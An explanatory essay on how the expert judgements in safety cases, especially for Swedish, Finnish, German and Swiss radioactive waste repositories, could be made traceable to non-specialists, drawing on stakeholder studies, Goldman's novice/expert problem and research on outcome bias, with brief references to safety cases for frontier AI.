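# Making the judgements in a safety case visible to non-specialists

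## Safety cases and the judgements inside them

A safety case sets out, step by step, the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Companies write them for nuclear plants, railways, offshore oil installations and self-driving cars, usually because a regulator or a board of directors has to decide whether to let a project go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to 1965, in the United Kingdom's nuclear industry. Elsewhere, companies still assured safety by following fixed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised the suspicion that a company could follow every rule without examining the safety of its whole system, and safety cases spread as the alternative. Researchers and developers have recently begun to adapt them to advanced AI systems.

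*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", often as a ceiling on the probability of a given harm. The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence for those claims may be test results, mathematical models, records of procedures or expert opinion. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, such as the version of the system, the people with access to it and the period before the case must be redone. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, so good test results are not a safety case without an explanation of why they are enough.

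The developer or operator writes the safety case, a reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker acts on it, though a regulator may both review and decide. The plan to extend SFR, a Swedish repository that holds short-lived radioactive waste in rock beneath the Baltic at Forsmark, went through these steps. Its operator, the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB), applied in December 2014. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority and a land and environment court each examined the application and recommended approval in the autumn of 2019, and the government gave permission in December 2021. SKB then needed a construction licence, which required it to send the authority a further safety analysis. SKB's *Handling of future human actions, PSAR version* (2023) is one of the documents supporting that analysis.

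It is uncertain whether all this reviewing catches errors. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work. Most practitioners consider them effective, but some critics think an adequate case is so hard to write and review that the exercise creates false confidence. Part of the difficulty is that much of a safety case rests on judgement, meaning a qualified person's choice or estimate that observation or calculation alone does not settle.

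### Performance assessment and its six stages

For a radioactive waste repository, much of the evidence in a safety case comes from performance assessment, the modelling of how the repository will behave over time. Analysts ask how radioactive material might escape, under what circumstances and how likely this is, and how it would affect people and the environment. Galson and Bailey, in *Performance assessment and the safety case*, also expect a safety case to contain a strategy for siting and design and another for managing the project, and they warn against relying unduly on numerical modelling.

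*Expert Judgement in Performance Assessment* (Wilmot and Galson, 2000) is the most careful inventory of the judgements involved. Wilmot and Galson were consultants to the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, which expected to review SKB's application for a spent fuel repository and wanted to know how to evaluate the expert judgements in it. They divided performance assessment into six stages and found judgements in every one. Their division is convenient, though others are possible (SKB laid out one of its own assessments in eleven steps).

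The assessment context comes first. It sets out what the assessment is for, what it will consider and how people will use its results. Every decision at this stage is a judgement, because no measurement could settle it. For example, assessors have to decide what to assume about people in the distant future, though nobody can model how societies will develop.

Next, geologists have to choose how many boreholes to drill at the site and where. Each hole costs money and yields data only for the rock it passes through, and too many would create short cuts through which radioactive material could reach the surface. So they drill a limited number and infer what lies in between. At the design stage, engineers choose, among other things, how thick to make the copper canisters that hold the fuel, weighing cost against an extra margin of safety.

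In the fourth stage, scenario development, the analysts decide what to include in the calculations. They start from a list of features, events and processes (FEPs). A fracture zone in the rock is a feature, an earthquake is an event, and the corrosion of a canister is a process. They then screen the list, and may remove an item because the regulations exclude it, because it is too improbable or because its consequences would be too small. They usually group what remains into scenarios, which are descriptions of possible courses of events, such as normal evolution, a new ice age or accidental drilling. Side calculations support some of the deletions, but Wilmot and Galson note that many rest on qualitative argument. The analysts therefore use judgement both to set the probability cut-off and to decide whether an event falls below it. If they cut freely, they may drop the issue that worries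 people most, but keeping nearly everything takes a great deal of effort and adds little confidence.

Countries can use a published international list of features, events and processes (FEPs) instead of starting afresh, but their assessments can then include judgements made by people who had no part in them. According to Galson and Bailey, the prevailing view is that structured exercises in the 1990s largely identified the FEPs worth considering, and little effort has gone into building fundamentally new lists since.

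Modellers then turn the scenarios into mathematics. They may treat groundwater as seeping throughout the rock or as running along a network of cracks, and the site data will not always show which is better. Writing the computer code requires further simplifications, such as trading some numerical accuracy for shorter computing time. In the last stage, parameterisation, analysts choose the values to put into the models. Some values, like the length of a time step, exist only in the model. Others describe physical properties, such as the porosity of the rock, and analysts must judge how far a measurement from one spot holds for the surrounding region.

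### Two reasons for judging

Wilmot and Galson give two reasons why experts resort to judgement. Often the information could be obtained in principle, but getting it would cost too much, take too long or be impracticable for some other reason. This usually applies to data. The other reason is that there is no other way to decide, which usually applies to how the assessment is conducted, such as which model to use or how far the calculations should extend. The two reasons can overlap. Unlimited boreholes might show which groundwater model fits best, so the choice of model falls partly under both.

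The difference affects what a reviewer can question. A developer might rely on expert opinion for sorption, the degree to which radioactive substances stick to the rock instead of moving with the water. The reviewer can then examine the value and ask whether an experiment would really have been too expensive, which depends on how strongly sorption affects the final dose. If the developer instead chose between two ways of representing the site because no test could decide between them, the reviewer can only weigh the reasons for the choice, provided that someone wrote them down.

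That proviso holds better for data than for anything else. A code uses a finite number of parameters, and developers commonly keep them in a database with a field for the source of each value. There is no obvious equivalent place to record assumptions inside the code. A reviewer may spot the main ones but depends on the developer to disclose the rest, and the developer may not have recognised them as judgements. Wilmot and Galson call such unrecognised choices implicit judgements. In their account, experts most often acknowledge their judgements at the parameterisation stage, but the decisions made at the start, in the assessment context, have the widest influence because they shape every later stage. A well-kept parameter database is therefore poor evidence that the important judgements have been recorded.

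### Scope, method and result: the case of the borehole

Separating an assessment's scope, method and result helps show what a reader would need to know. The scope is the set of hazards, scenarios, alternatives, time spans and criteria that the assessors include. It also covers the conditions of validity that Buhl and colleagues call scope. The method is how they do the analysis, including their models, data, tests, scoring rules and statistical choices. The result is what they report, such as a dose, a failure rate or a finding that a system has not crossed a threshold.

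One good example is future drilling, which SKB has analysed in detail for its planned spent fuel repository at Forsmark. The fuel would lie in copper canisters more than 400 metres underground. Long after people have forgotten the repository, a crew looking for minerals might drill into a canister.

Whether to include this event is a matter of scope. SKB's *Handling of future human actions in the safety assessment SR-Site* (2010) starts from 23 kinds of human action that could affect the repository, from heat stores to acid pollution. SKB considered only inadvertent acts, on the principle that the present generation cannot protect later generations from what they do knowingly. It concluded that drilling was the only one that could lead directly to a broken canister and was also inadvertent, technically possible, practically feasible and plausible. Following the regulator's guidance, it left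 drilling out of the risk summation, the total that weights each scenario's dose by its probability. A reader who asks only whether SKB "looked at" drilling will correctly be told yes, but won't learn that the overall risk figure excludes it.

No experiment can show how often people will drill, so analysts have to choose a method for dealing with the question. One is elicitation, a structured procedure in which a facilitator questions experts and records their estimates and reasons. Wilmot and Galson report several large exercises of this kind on human intrusion, including the frequency of drilling. Twelve years later, Galson and Bailey saw little scientific basis for predicting human actions in the far future, and recommended that analysts assume a stylised intrusion and work out the consequences. They also suggest explaining that most scenario probabilities are degrees of belief. If treated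 as weights, these may add up to more than one, unlike the probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios.

SKB used a stylised scenario, which assumed that a drill hits a canister 300 years after closure at the earliest. The 300-year limit is a judgement. The studies SKB cites generally assume that archives, land-use restrictions and similar safeguards will last between 100 and 500 years, and a German working group on the same problem chose 500.

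In SKB's detailed calculation, a member of the drilling crew working in the contaminated area 300 years after closure would receive 130 millisieverts an hour. Natural background radiation gives a person at least 1 millisievert a year. (The summary of the same document has a higher figure, 500.) Nearly all of the 130 comes from one radioactive form of silver. SKB assumed that all the silver in the canister comes up the hole, although the drill would bring up only about 3 per cent of the fuel. If the silver came up in the same proportion as the fuel, the dose rate would fall to about 4 millisieverts an hour. A worker would accumulate 1,000 millisieverts, the level that SKB gives for radiation sickness, in less than eight hours at the higher rate and in about 250 hours at the lower one. SKB calls the assumption about the silver pessimistic, and it is defensible as caution, but it alone accounts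 for the thirtyfold difference in the dose rate.

The choice of which events to include can change the figures even more. In its 2023 assessment of SFR, SKB calculated a maximum annual dose of 0.0056 millisieverts for the base case. If someone drills a household well into one of the waste vaults, the maximum is 1.3 millisieverts, more than 200 times as much. The higher figure also depends on SKB's judgement that nobody could drill such a well before the year 3000, because most of the ground above the vaults will still be under the sea until then. SKB reports both figures and describes its drilling scenarios as illustrative, without claiming that they are complete. A reader who saw only the base case would not know that another event could lead to a much higher dose.

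The same distinctions apply to a safety case for an advanced AI system. Buhl and colleagues sketch one that rests on an "inability argument", the claim that a model could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried. Its scope is a set of dangerous capabilities, a stated form of public access and a year of expected improvement in the tools around the model. The method includes consulting experts on where to set the danger thresholds and testing the model against them, and the result is that the model crosses none. Feakins and colleagues object to the scope of much of this literature. They argue that it concentrates on the finished model at release and covers little of the decision-making during development, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering choices made throughout its development, with testing as only one step.

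### What a result leaves out

A dose or a test score results from a long series of choices, and many different sets of choices can produce the same result. A low drilling dose may reflect a sound design, but it may also reflect a late date for the drilling or an assumption about how much silver reaches the surface. In SKB's calculation, the dose rate to the crew drops below 1 millisievert an hour if the drilling takes place about 5,000 years after closure instead of 300. A reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell which choices produced it.

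The reader also can't tell whether the experts leaned towards caution. *Considerations of Future Human Actions* (Wuest, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the doses from drilling at the planned Swiss repository stay well below the regulatory limits. It adds that consequences for the region's biosphere appeared only under worst-case assumptions. This makes the finding considerably stronger, because lenient assumptions could have led to the same statement about the limits.

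SKB presents its drilling doses as illustrations of possible consequences and expressly not as estimates of what would happen, although a dose rate of 130 millisieverts an hour reads like a forecast. Wilmot and Galson take the same view of performance assessment results in general.

In each of these cases, the reader lacks traceability, the ability to follow a result back to the data, assumptions and people behind it. A regulator with access to the project's files may be able to do this. Outsiders, who according to Wilmot and Galson often care more about what experts analysed than about how, depend on what the developer chose to record and publish. If nobody recorded an assumption when adding it to the code, even the regulator will have trouble finding it later.

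## What non-specialists ask about a safety assessment

Wilmot and Galson write that stakeholder concerns "often focus on what is analysed within an assessment rather than on how". A stakeholder is any person or organisation that a decision affects or that takes part in it, including regulators as well as residents. Regulators have to check how an assessment works, so the remark presumably refers to stakeholders other than regulators.

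The sentence comes from a passage on turning conceptual models, such as groundwater running through cracks in the rock, into computer code. Wilmot and Galson mention stakeholders only to introduce their warning about undocumented judgements made during coding. They cite no study of what stakeholders ask. Elsewhere they expect public debate to focus more on overall issues and approaches than on technical detail, again without citing a source.

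Some of their advice fits this expectation closely. They advise dialogue with stakeholders on the assessment context, the choice of site, the rules for screening out events and the choice of scenarios. For models, code and parameters, they recommend peer review, quality assurance, documentation and elicitation. If outsiders do have questions about the models, they have no obvious place to ask them under this division.

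"What is analysed" means the scope of an assessment, which people often confuse with its result. A resident who asks what dose an earthquake would cause is asking about a result. Many people also have questions that no safety assessment addresses, such as whether their country should use nuclear power. Evidence that the public cares about doses or energy policy therefore does not by itself confirm the claim.

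### Questions that come before the assessment

The nearest thing to a test is RISCOM II, a European research project that ran from November 2000 to October 2003 in Sweden, the United Kingdom, Finland, France and the Czech Republic. Andersson, Westerlind and colleagues (2003) explain in *Transparency and Public Participation in Radioactive Waste Management* that the partners wanted the project because experts had mostly written performance assessments for other experts, but the readers now included members of the public, concerned groups and communities near possible sites. They add that better information material alone would not meet these new readers' demands.

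The project's first work package dealt with values in performance assessment. Andersson, Chataignier and colleagues (2003) summarise its early results in *Public Values and Stakeholder Involvement*. Most of the group worked for regulators, nuclear companies, technical institutes or consultancies. One of them, Daniel Galson, also co-wrote the sentence about "what" and "how", so the project was not a fully independent check on that sentence.

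In France, the organisers brought performance assessment specialists together with people chosen to represent the wider public, after each group had separately identified themes for discussion. The military origins of the French nuclear programme, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and a tradition of official secrecy had polarised opinion. The non-specialists did not see performance assessment as a main issue. They wanted to talk first about nuclear energy, energy policy and how the country would reach its decision. They also wanted citizens to take part throughout the research and decision-making, instead of being asked to accept the outcome at the end. The specialists assumed that they would supply the analysis and the decision-makers would make the ethical choices.

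When the conversation did reach performance assessment, the non-specialists were interested in the scenarios, the time scales and the comparison between deep disposal and surface storage. These are all matters of scope, which supports Wilmot and Galson. But the non-specialists preferred to start with the wider context, so the meetings covered the core technical topics only in part. Andersson and colleagues add that both sides may have been reluctant to discuss unfamiliar subjects. The support is therefore fairly weak, because the meetings cannot show much about which parts of the assessment people would have questioned. Andersson and colleagues also do not say how many people attended.

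A later French case followed a similar course. In 2016, the public institute that advises France on nuclear safety opened part of its work on Cigéo, a planned deep repository in eastern France, to civil-society representatives. It met them to discuss the safety options file, which describes a planned installation's main safety features so that the safety authority can give an opinion. Kerveillant, Lorino and colleagues (2024), in *L’ouverture au public du projet CIGEO*, observed the exchanges and found that the representatives' questions went beyond the technical frame set by the safety organisations. The researchers describe the resulting changes as real but limited. They also think it essential for the public to look beyond purely technical questions, partly because institutional experts have far greater resources for dealing with those questions. So the study is evidence that people raise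 wider issues, but it doesn't show that they found the technical method uninteresting.

The Czech team examined existing public surveys and held initial discussions with stakeholders. It found that people knew little about nuclear waste but wanted to know more. Local representatives feared that a repository would harm tourism and property values. They also thought the authorities should consider alternatives such as transmutation, which would convert long-lived radioactive elements into shorter-lived ones. The team concluded that an environmental impact assessment would be better for communicating with the public than a performance assessment, which seemed too abstract.

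Researchers analysed documents and other texts about the selection of a site for spent nuclear fuel in Finland and found that safety was the main argument on both sides. Opponents wanted to postpone geological disposal in case a better option emerged, while some public authorities replied that prolonged interim storage would carry more risk. Some national organisations had an objection that groundwater modelling could not resolve. They would not separate the waste from decisions on nuclear power, because accepting that disposal was safe would mean accepting nuclear power too.

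### Worst cases, individuals and dramatic events

The British contribution came mainly from Nirex, the company then planning the disposal of some of the country's radioactive waste. Nirex reviewed the whole assessment process and criticised the way analysts screen features, events and processes (FEPs), which looks robust because it is systematic but can obscure the overall picture and lose items that worry the public. The British participants thought that scenario development could benefit from wider discussion, whereas uncertainty in data and models called for experts and peer review. Wilmot and Galson made almost the same division. However, this is a view among professionals and does not establish what the public wanted to discuss.

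The project also ran dialogue experiments in the United Kingdom. CORDIS, the European Commission's service for publishing research results, reports that participants made "minimal" use of the information available. It suggests providing information where it would help most, for example to explain the dialogue's purpose and how it relates to the decision. If participants used little information of any kind, their silence about method may not have been specific to that topic.

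Andersson and colleagues list three ways in which public concerns may clash with experts' methods. They present these as examples of possible challenges and do not count how often anyone raised them.

People may want to know about the worst case when the experts have calculated probabilities. Suppose an event would give someone a dose of 100 millisieverts and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year. Weighted by its probability, it adds only 0.01 millisieverts to that person's expected dose for the year. An analyst may report the smaller number because it allows a fair comparison between likely and unlikely events, but a resident may care more about the dose she would receive if the event happened.

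Individual doses and group averages clash in a similar way. Analysts often calculate the average dose to a critical group, meaning the people they expect to be most exposed. Suppose one person in a group of 20 drinks from their own contaminated well and receives 2 millisieverts, while the others receive nothing. The average is 0.1 millisieverts. That may be a reasonable figure to compare with a standard for the group, but it is a poor answer to the well's owner, whose dose is 20 times higher.

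Non-specialists tend to picture tangible or spectacular events, while analysts work through structured lists. The analysts include many of the less likely events in the base scenario and its variants, so someone who looks for a particular disaster may not find it under its own name.

Only the clash over events and lists is mainly about scope. Weighting doses by probability and averaging them over a group are statistical choices, so they belong to the method. A resident who insists on hearing the worst case is objecting to a method, even if she has no interest in computer code and never uses the word "method". An expert who classes her question as a "what" question will probably point to a scenario that the assessment already includes, which doesn't answer her objection.

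### Asking newcomers about method

In most of these cases, people chose their own topics. German researchers instead asked newcomers to work on technical questions. Their project, TRANSENS, sought people who had no stake in the choice of a repository site and no declared interest in nuclear waste. *Transdisciplinary research on the safety case for nuclear waste repositories* (Heiermann and Olszok, 2024) describes two of its workshops. Heiermann was on the research team and Olszok was a participant.

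The six participants were all men of similar age, and all were doctoral students in chemistry, geosciences or engineering at Clausthal University of Technology. None had studied nuclear waste. People who worked on nuclear waste had told the researchers about "difficult stakeholders", who know a relevant discipline well but do not know how a repository system works as a whole. The researchers chose the students to stand in for these stakeholders. The students count as non-specialists here, although few members of the public are nearly as educated.

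The organisers gave introductions of about ten minutes and then mostly let the students talk. They asked which indicators the students would use to demonstrate safety, where uncertainty might come from, and how to classify it and explain it to the public. They also asked the students to sketch graphs. An indicator is a quantity, such as the amount of radioactivity passing from the rock into the biosphere, that signals a condition nobody can observe directly.

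The students said a good indicator should be relevant, practicable, easy to explain and measurable, and should account for uncertainty. Heiermann and Olszok compared these properties with a list the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 1994. The two lists had much in common, but the students left out the properties concerning how to calculate an indicator's value. They seemed to assume that this was straightforward and that experts already had good methods for it.

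This is probably the best evidence for the claim about "what" and "how". The organisers had asked six people with scientific training to think about assessing safety, and the six largely passed over the calculation. This also fits their wish for something measurable, which was not on the agency's list. Heiermann and Olszok suggest that the public might value a figure that seems real and that people could compare with earlier model calculations. People could use a measurement to check a model without examining its inner workings.

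The students did ask how experts set reference values and limits, who had collected the data and who had made the calculations. When they listed sources of uncertainty, they put time first, followed by changes in society and politics. They also named modelling assumptions, variation in parameters, numerical effects and human error.

The students then tried to sort the uncertainties. They considered dividing them into controllable and uncontrollable ones, or grouping them by the discipline that could reduce them, so that geologists would deal with the rock and materials scientists with the containers. A third scheme had three levels, and an uncertainty at the highest level would end the project. None of these schemes satisfied them. But despite having had very little instruction in the subject, they concluded that choosing the categories was a judgement that could change the safety evaluation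 itself, and they agreed unanimously that it would influence what people did afterwards.

The students also had strong views about time scales. One participant said he cared about the next 1,000 years and not about who would own his property after that. Heiermann and Olszok conclude that this nearer future mattered most to the group, although the assessment period is a million years. The students often described safety as a probability without saying of what. The examples they gave were as different as "something goes wrong" and "I get cancer". They considered risk a poor concept for public communication because statistical relationships are hard to explain.

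The students' sketches differed greatly in how much of the method they would have shown. One proposal was to plot the highest dose from each scenario over time beside the legal limit, so that viewers could spot the scenarios that needed more work. This would show results, particularly the worst ones. Another was an interactive diagram with a bubble for each uncertainty, which users could click for details and links to related uncertainties. This would also show part of the method, but the size of the bubbles would be meaningful only if experts had a common way of judging how much each uncertainty mattered. The students also discussed reducing the uncertainties in each scenario to a single number, which could be shown in a bar chart. Heiermann and Olszok accept that non-experts might not understand how that number was calculated.

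The record of these discussions is limited. Facilitators and observers took notes but made no recordings, and they interpreted the absence of objections as agreement. The participants also trusted science and scientists more than most Germans do, which may be why they assumed that someone had taken care of the calculations. People who distrusted the developer might well have asked about the calculations first.

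### People who did question the method

The Finnish opponents of geological disposal had less trust. They asked for alternatives and doubted the research results, the neutrality of the research, and its starting points and assumptions. Assumptions are central to the method, and these critics raised them without prompting from a workshop organiser. Andersson and colleagues reproduce part of a Swedish collection of arguments, which includes the view that citizens of a municipality should influence how risks are assessed. The collection came from a review of SKB's research programme in which many organisations took part, so it may not represent the views of individual residents.

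More recent examples come from a workshop in Bern on 18 May 2022. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Building Confidence in the Face of Uncertainty* summarises the discussions. The sixty participants came from sixteen countries and included technical specialists, policymakers, members of a TRANSENS citizens' group and representatives of places that might host a repository or had agreed to do so. The summary seldom identifies who made each remark in the table discussions, so some of the views below may have come from professionals.

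At the table on information, participants were very interested in the waste container, partly because its processes and time scales were more familiar to them. They encouraged the use of worst-case scenarios and did not dwell on models. This fits the expected pattern, but they also wanted to understand how research led to data and then to results, and they asked the experts to document the reasons for their decisions, at least the big ones. Participants at another table recognised that some readers would be content with a summary without numbers, while others would ask how the analysts had calculated a dose and what they had assumed.

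Participants at a discussion table on uncertainty raised the validity of models and data, but most of their concerns were about people. They worried that political instability could end support for a repository, and that an organisation might keep using familiar tools after better ones became available. They also feared that later staff would stick to old decisions after forgetting the reasons for them. This last concern is about traceability, though participants reached it by thinking about institutions rather than computer models.

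In Switzerland, residents take part in choosing a site through bodies called regional conferences. Gabriela Winkler, a local representative with long experience, described the safety group of the conference for Nördlich Lägern, one of the three regions then under consideration. Its members decided not to become specialists in geology or waste. Instead, they questioned the institutions and scientists involved, then checked whether the answers were understandable and consistent with each other. It took them quite a while to persuade the institutions to disclose what still needed investigation as well as what they had found. Comparing answers lets lay people test an assessment without repeating its calculations, although it would miss an assumption that all the experts shared.

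Thomas Feer, from the Zürich Nordost conference, asked whose judgement would count if the experts and the regional conferences disagreed. He thought scientific work was valuable only if scientists explained it and its uncertainties openly to lay people. He also said that local communities wanted certainty about radioactivity. Experts may struggle to satisfy both wishes, because an honest account of the method will reveal more uncertainty.

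The Swedish speakers described several kinds of outsider. Allan Hedin of SKB said that focus groups in the municipalities often spent a lot of time studying the company's reports. Östhammar, which will host the spent fuel repository, already has a nuclear power plant and many residents who know a lot about spent fuel. People asked him how SKB could say anything about a million years, how it knew that its safety case was complete, and what it made of the high doses from drilling into a canister. Annika Bratt of the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority said that environmental groups and critical researchers had repeatedly raised specific topics such as copper corrosion, usually in isolation from the wider safety case. A court also asked the authority to list every uncertainty in the case and explain how SKB was dealing with each one. The authority did so, but Bratt thought the length of the list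 might have made the uncertainty seem greater than it was.

### How far the claim holds

Wilmot and Galson's sentence is fairly accurate if read literally, as a claim about the step from conceptual models to computer code. Hardly anyone outside the expert group seems to have asked about that step, though the German students came closest when they mentioned numerical effects. The sentence is too broad if "how" covers the whole method, because outsiders in Finland, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland asked about assumptions, limits, the origin of the data or the reasons for decisions. Many of them had followed the subject for years or distrusted the developer, so a first public meeting may be a poor guide to what people will eventually want to know.

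No study here collected outsiders' questions and counted how many concerned scope, method or results, so the evidence can't justify the word "often". The groups were small or of unstated size, and many participants were unusually well educated or closely involved. Nearly all the evidence is European, and all of it concerns radioactive waste, where the time scales are extreme and local people may have decades to learn the subject. We do not know whether people ask similar questions about a railway or an AI system.

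## Why the method draws less attention

Outsiders may pass over the method of a safety assessment because they cannot follow it or because they care more about something else. Experts may also have settled the method among themselves, and outsiders may see no reason to ask about it if the result is reassuring or they trust the expert. These explanations overlap but call for different remedies. A clearer report would help a reader who cannot follow the method, but it would do little for one who wanted a say in which hazards the analysts studied.

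### A novice between two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Another expert could check both against her own opinions on the subject, but the novice has none, or not enough confidence in them. Goldman also assumes that the novice lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before deciding.

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot judge from his own knowledge. Sometimes he does not know a word, such as "sorption", and a glossary would help. But he may also understand a statement and still be unable to assess it. Anyone can understand SKB's assumption that all the silver in a canister comes up the drill hole, but few people know whether it is reasonable, and a glossary would not help them judge.

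Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can still use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. The novice can use the arguments without judging their premises. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, although a practised debater can give the same impression. The Swiss residents used this kind of evidence when they compared institutions' answers instead of studying geology.

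Interests are often easier to discover than the judgements in an analysis. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The developer of a repository or an AI system has an equally obvious interest in its own safety case. A reader who knows this has a reason to be cautious, but still doesn't know which parts of the analysis to check.

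Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse, but anyone outside at the time can see whether the prediction was right. The most important predictions about a repository concern radiation doses thousands of years from now. It may be possible to check predictions about an AI model within months, so its developer could in principle build a track record that a repository operator cannot.

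Agreement among experts looks like the simplest evidence of all, but Goldman shows that its value depends on how they came to agree. Suppose expert X accepts a hypothesis H, for example that the canisters will last, and expert Y then accepts it too. The weight of their joint opinion is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H),

where X and Y stand for each expert's acceptance of H. The second fraction is what Y adds. It compares how likely Y is to agree with X when H is true and when it is false.

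Suppose, using invented numbers, that X would accept H 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 30 per cent if it were false. X's opinion then has a weight of 3, and a reader who began with even odds should now be 75 per cent confident. If Y is equally reliable and works independently, the joint weight is 9 and the reader's confidence should rise to 90 per cent. But if Y goes along with X 80 per cent of the time whether or not H is true, Y's opinion has a weight of 1 and the reader should stay at 75 per cent. By this reasoning, a regulator's approval should raise the reader's confidence only if the regulator would have been less likely to approve a mistaken case than a sound one.

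In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he denies that the principle about independence holds in general. He argues that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption.

Levy (2024) raises a more damaging objection in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are the right ones, but thinks a novice needs expertise to use them. Scientists constantly rely on colleagues whose work they cannot repeat, and the proper amount of reliance varies by field, so an outsider can't tell whether experts who agree are relying on one another too much. According to Levy, people use such evidence to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones, which works only if they trusted the right people to begin with. His argument is philosophical and he does not test it on novices,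 but it fits a resident reading a safety case fairly well. She usually has one long document from the developer and a regulator's verdict on it, without the open dispute that would make Goldman's evidence easiest to use.

So lack of competence explains why outsiders cannot settle questions of method. It explains less well why they don't ask them, because asking what someone assumed takes far less knowledge than judging the answer. The German doctoral students had the training to ask about the calculations but mostly did not. The Finnish opponents of disposal questioned the researchers' assumptions and, as far as the record shows, had no comparable training.

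### What people have at stake

People may pay more attention to scope because they can see their own values in it. Choosing which time span to consider is recognisably a decision about whose safety counts, whereas choosing a groundwater model looks like a matter for hydrologists. This explanation fits the French non-specialists in RISCOM II, who wanted to discuss energy policy first.

Andersson and colleagues report that the French specialists saw the division in much the same way, placing science at the core of performance assessment and public values at its edges, where values could help frame the analysis or bring its results into a decision. The specialists accepted that technical matters and values overlapped in defining acceptable risk, choosing scenarios and handling time, all of which belong largely to the scope.

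The Finnish documents on choosing a site show how much people can argue about without mentioning a model. Every party agreed that Finland should deal with its own waste and that the generations who had benefited from nuclear power should take responsibility for it, but they disagreed about what a responsible solution was. Supporters talked about the municipality's economic welfare, while some local people feared for its image. Andersson and colleagues also observe that opponents of disposal gave more attention to issues than to reasons. But these documents were about whether and where to build, so one would expect little in them about modelling.

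The weakness of this explanation is that choices of method also involve values. The owner of a contaminated well has as much at stake in the averaging of doses as in any decision about scenarios, but she may not know that anyone chose to average them. What she has at stake can explain her interest in scope, but she may be silent about the averaging only because nobody told her about it.

### Methods built on agreement among experts

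In *From Risk Analysis to the Safety Case*, Drottz Sjöberg (2004) tried to find out what assessment experts took for granted. Between April and August 2001 she interviewed ten experts in Sweden and five in Finland, who worked for safety authorities, the companies planning the repositories or a Finnish research centre. She let the conversations depart from her script, and almost none covered every question in the hour or so available. The study also included two group discussions, and at the second she presented her interpretation to several of the people she had interviewed.

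The experts described their work as fairly free, because it had few established methods. Some contrasted a repository with a reactor, a closed and well-defined system that analysts can study with standard models. One said that standardisation had been worthwhile for reactors because companies built many of them, but was not worthwhile for a single repository in a single place. Instead, the experts chose parameters on the recommendation of other experts and followed "traditions", or agreed ways of working.

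They also said that the work had changed. Calculated figures had mattered most in earlier assessments, but by 2001 the experts put more weight on explaining how the whole repository would behave. Nobody could test the whole repository, so they relied on informed judgement and agreement to decide whether the explanation was good enough. Combining many models also meant simplifying them, and Drottz Sjöberg notes that experts had not necessarily tested the logic behind these simplifications.

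At the end, Drottz Sjöberg lists beliefs that she thinks the experts took for granted. One is that cautious estimates make up for the uncertainty in a complicated system. Another is that colleagues with criticisms will come forward. The experts also seemed to assume that a regulator could reach an independent judgement with far less money and staff than the developer. She does not say that these beliefs are false, but she asks what it would take to discover that the experts had agreed on something wrong. She fears groupthink, the tendency of a close group to resist criticism of its shared conclusions. Goldman's arithmetic supports this concern, because opinions that depend on one another add little evidence.

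These interviews are good evidence that agreement shaped the method, but because Drottz Sjöberg interviewed no outsiders, they are poor evidence that outsiders cannot follow it. They also suggest that experts can have the same difficulty as the public. When the Swedish radiation authority replaced its limit on dose with a limit on risk, one expert thought the change rather simple, but admitted that other researchers had found it as unclear as the public had. Another said of specialists in neighbouring fields that "we cannot use what we cannot understand".

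The move away from pure calculation could even have made the method easier to follow. An account of why water moves slowly through a particular rock is closer to ordinary language than a table of parameters is. In her Nirex-sponsored thesis, *Earth Science, Environmental Risk and Decision Making*, Littleboy concludes that scientists and the public can best share knowledge through qualitative, conceptual models. She is less hopeful that they will reach a shared understanding, even if such models start a debate.

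Experts' views of what the public needed to know may have mattered as much as the difficulty of the subject. One expert interviewed by Drottz Sjöberg doubted that the public needed to know much about the properties of waste. Another thought people needed to know the experts' credentials but not the technical details. Experts who believe this have little reason to explain their method to outsiders, who then have little to ask about. The implicit judgements Wilmot and Galson describe are the extreme case, because nobody can ask about an assumption that even the person making it has not noticed.

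### Judging a decision by how it turned out

A good result may also protect the reasoning behind it from criticism, because people tend to rate the thinking behind a decision more highly when it turns out well. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 American undergraduates descriptions of 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking, from −3 for incorrect and inexcusable to 3 for clearly correct. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation for a 55-year-old man. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that it had failed, although the physician had known the same things in both versions.

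Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The students rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of the pairs and the failed version higher in 9 per cent. They gave equal ratings in the rest, often because they remembered their earlier answer. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no but still showed the bias.

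Twenty students is a very small sample, but the finding has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when the physician had. It was still 0.64 among the few dozen participants who said that outcomes should not count. Most participants thought that the outcome should affect their rating, so their bias reflected a view they held more than a mistake.

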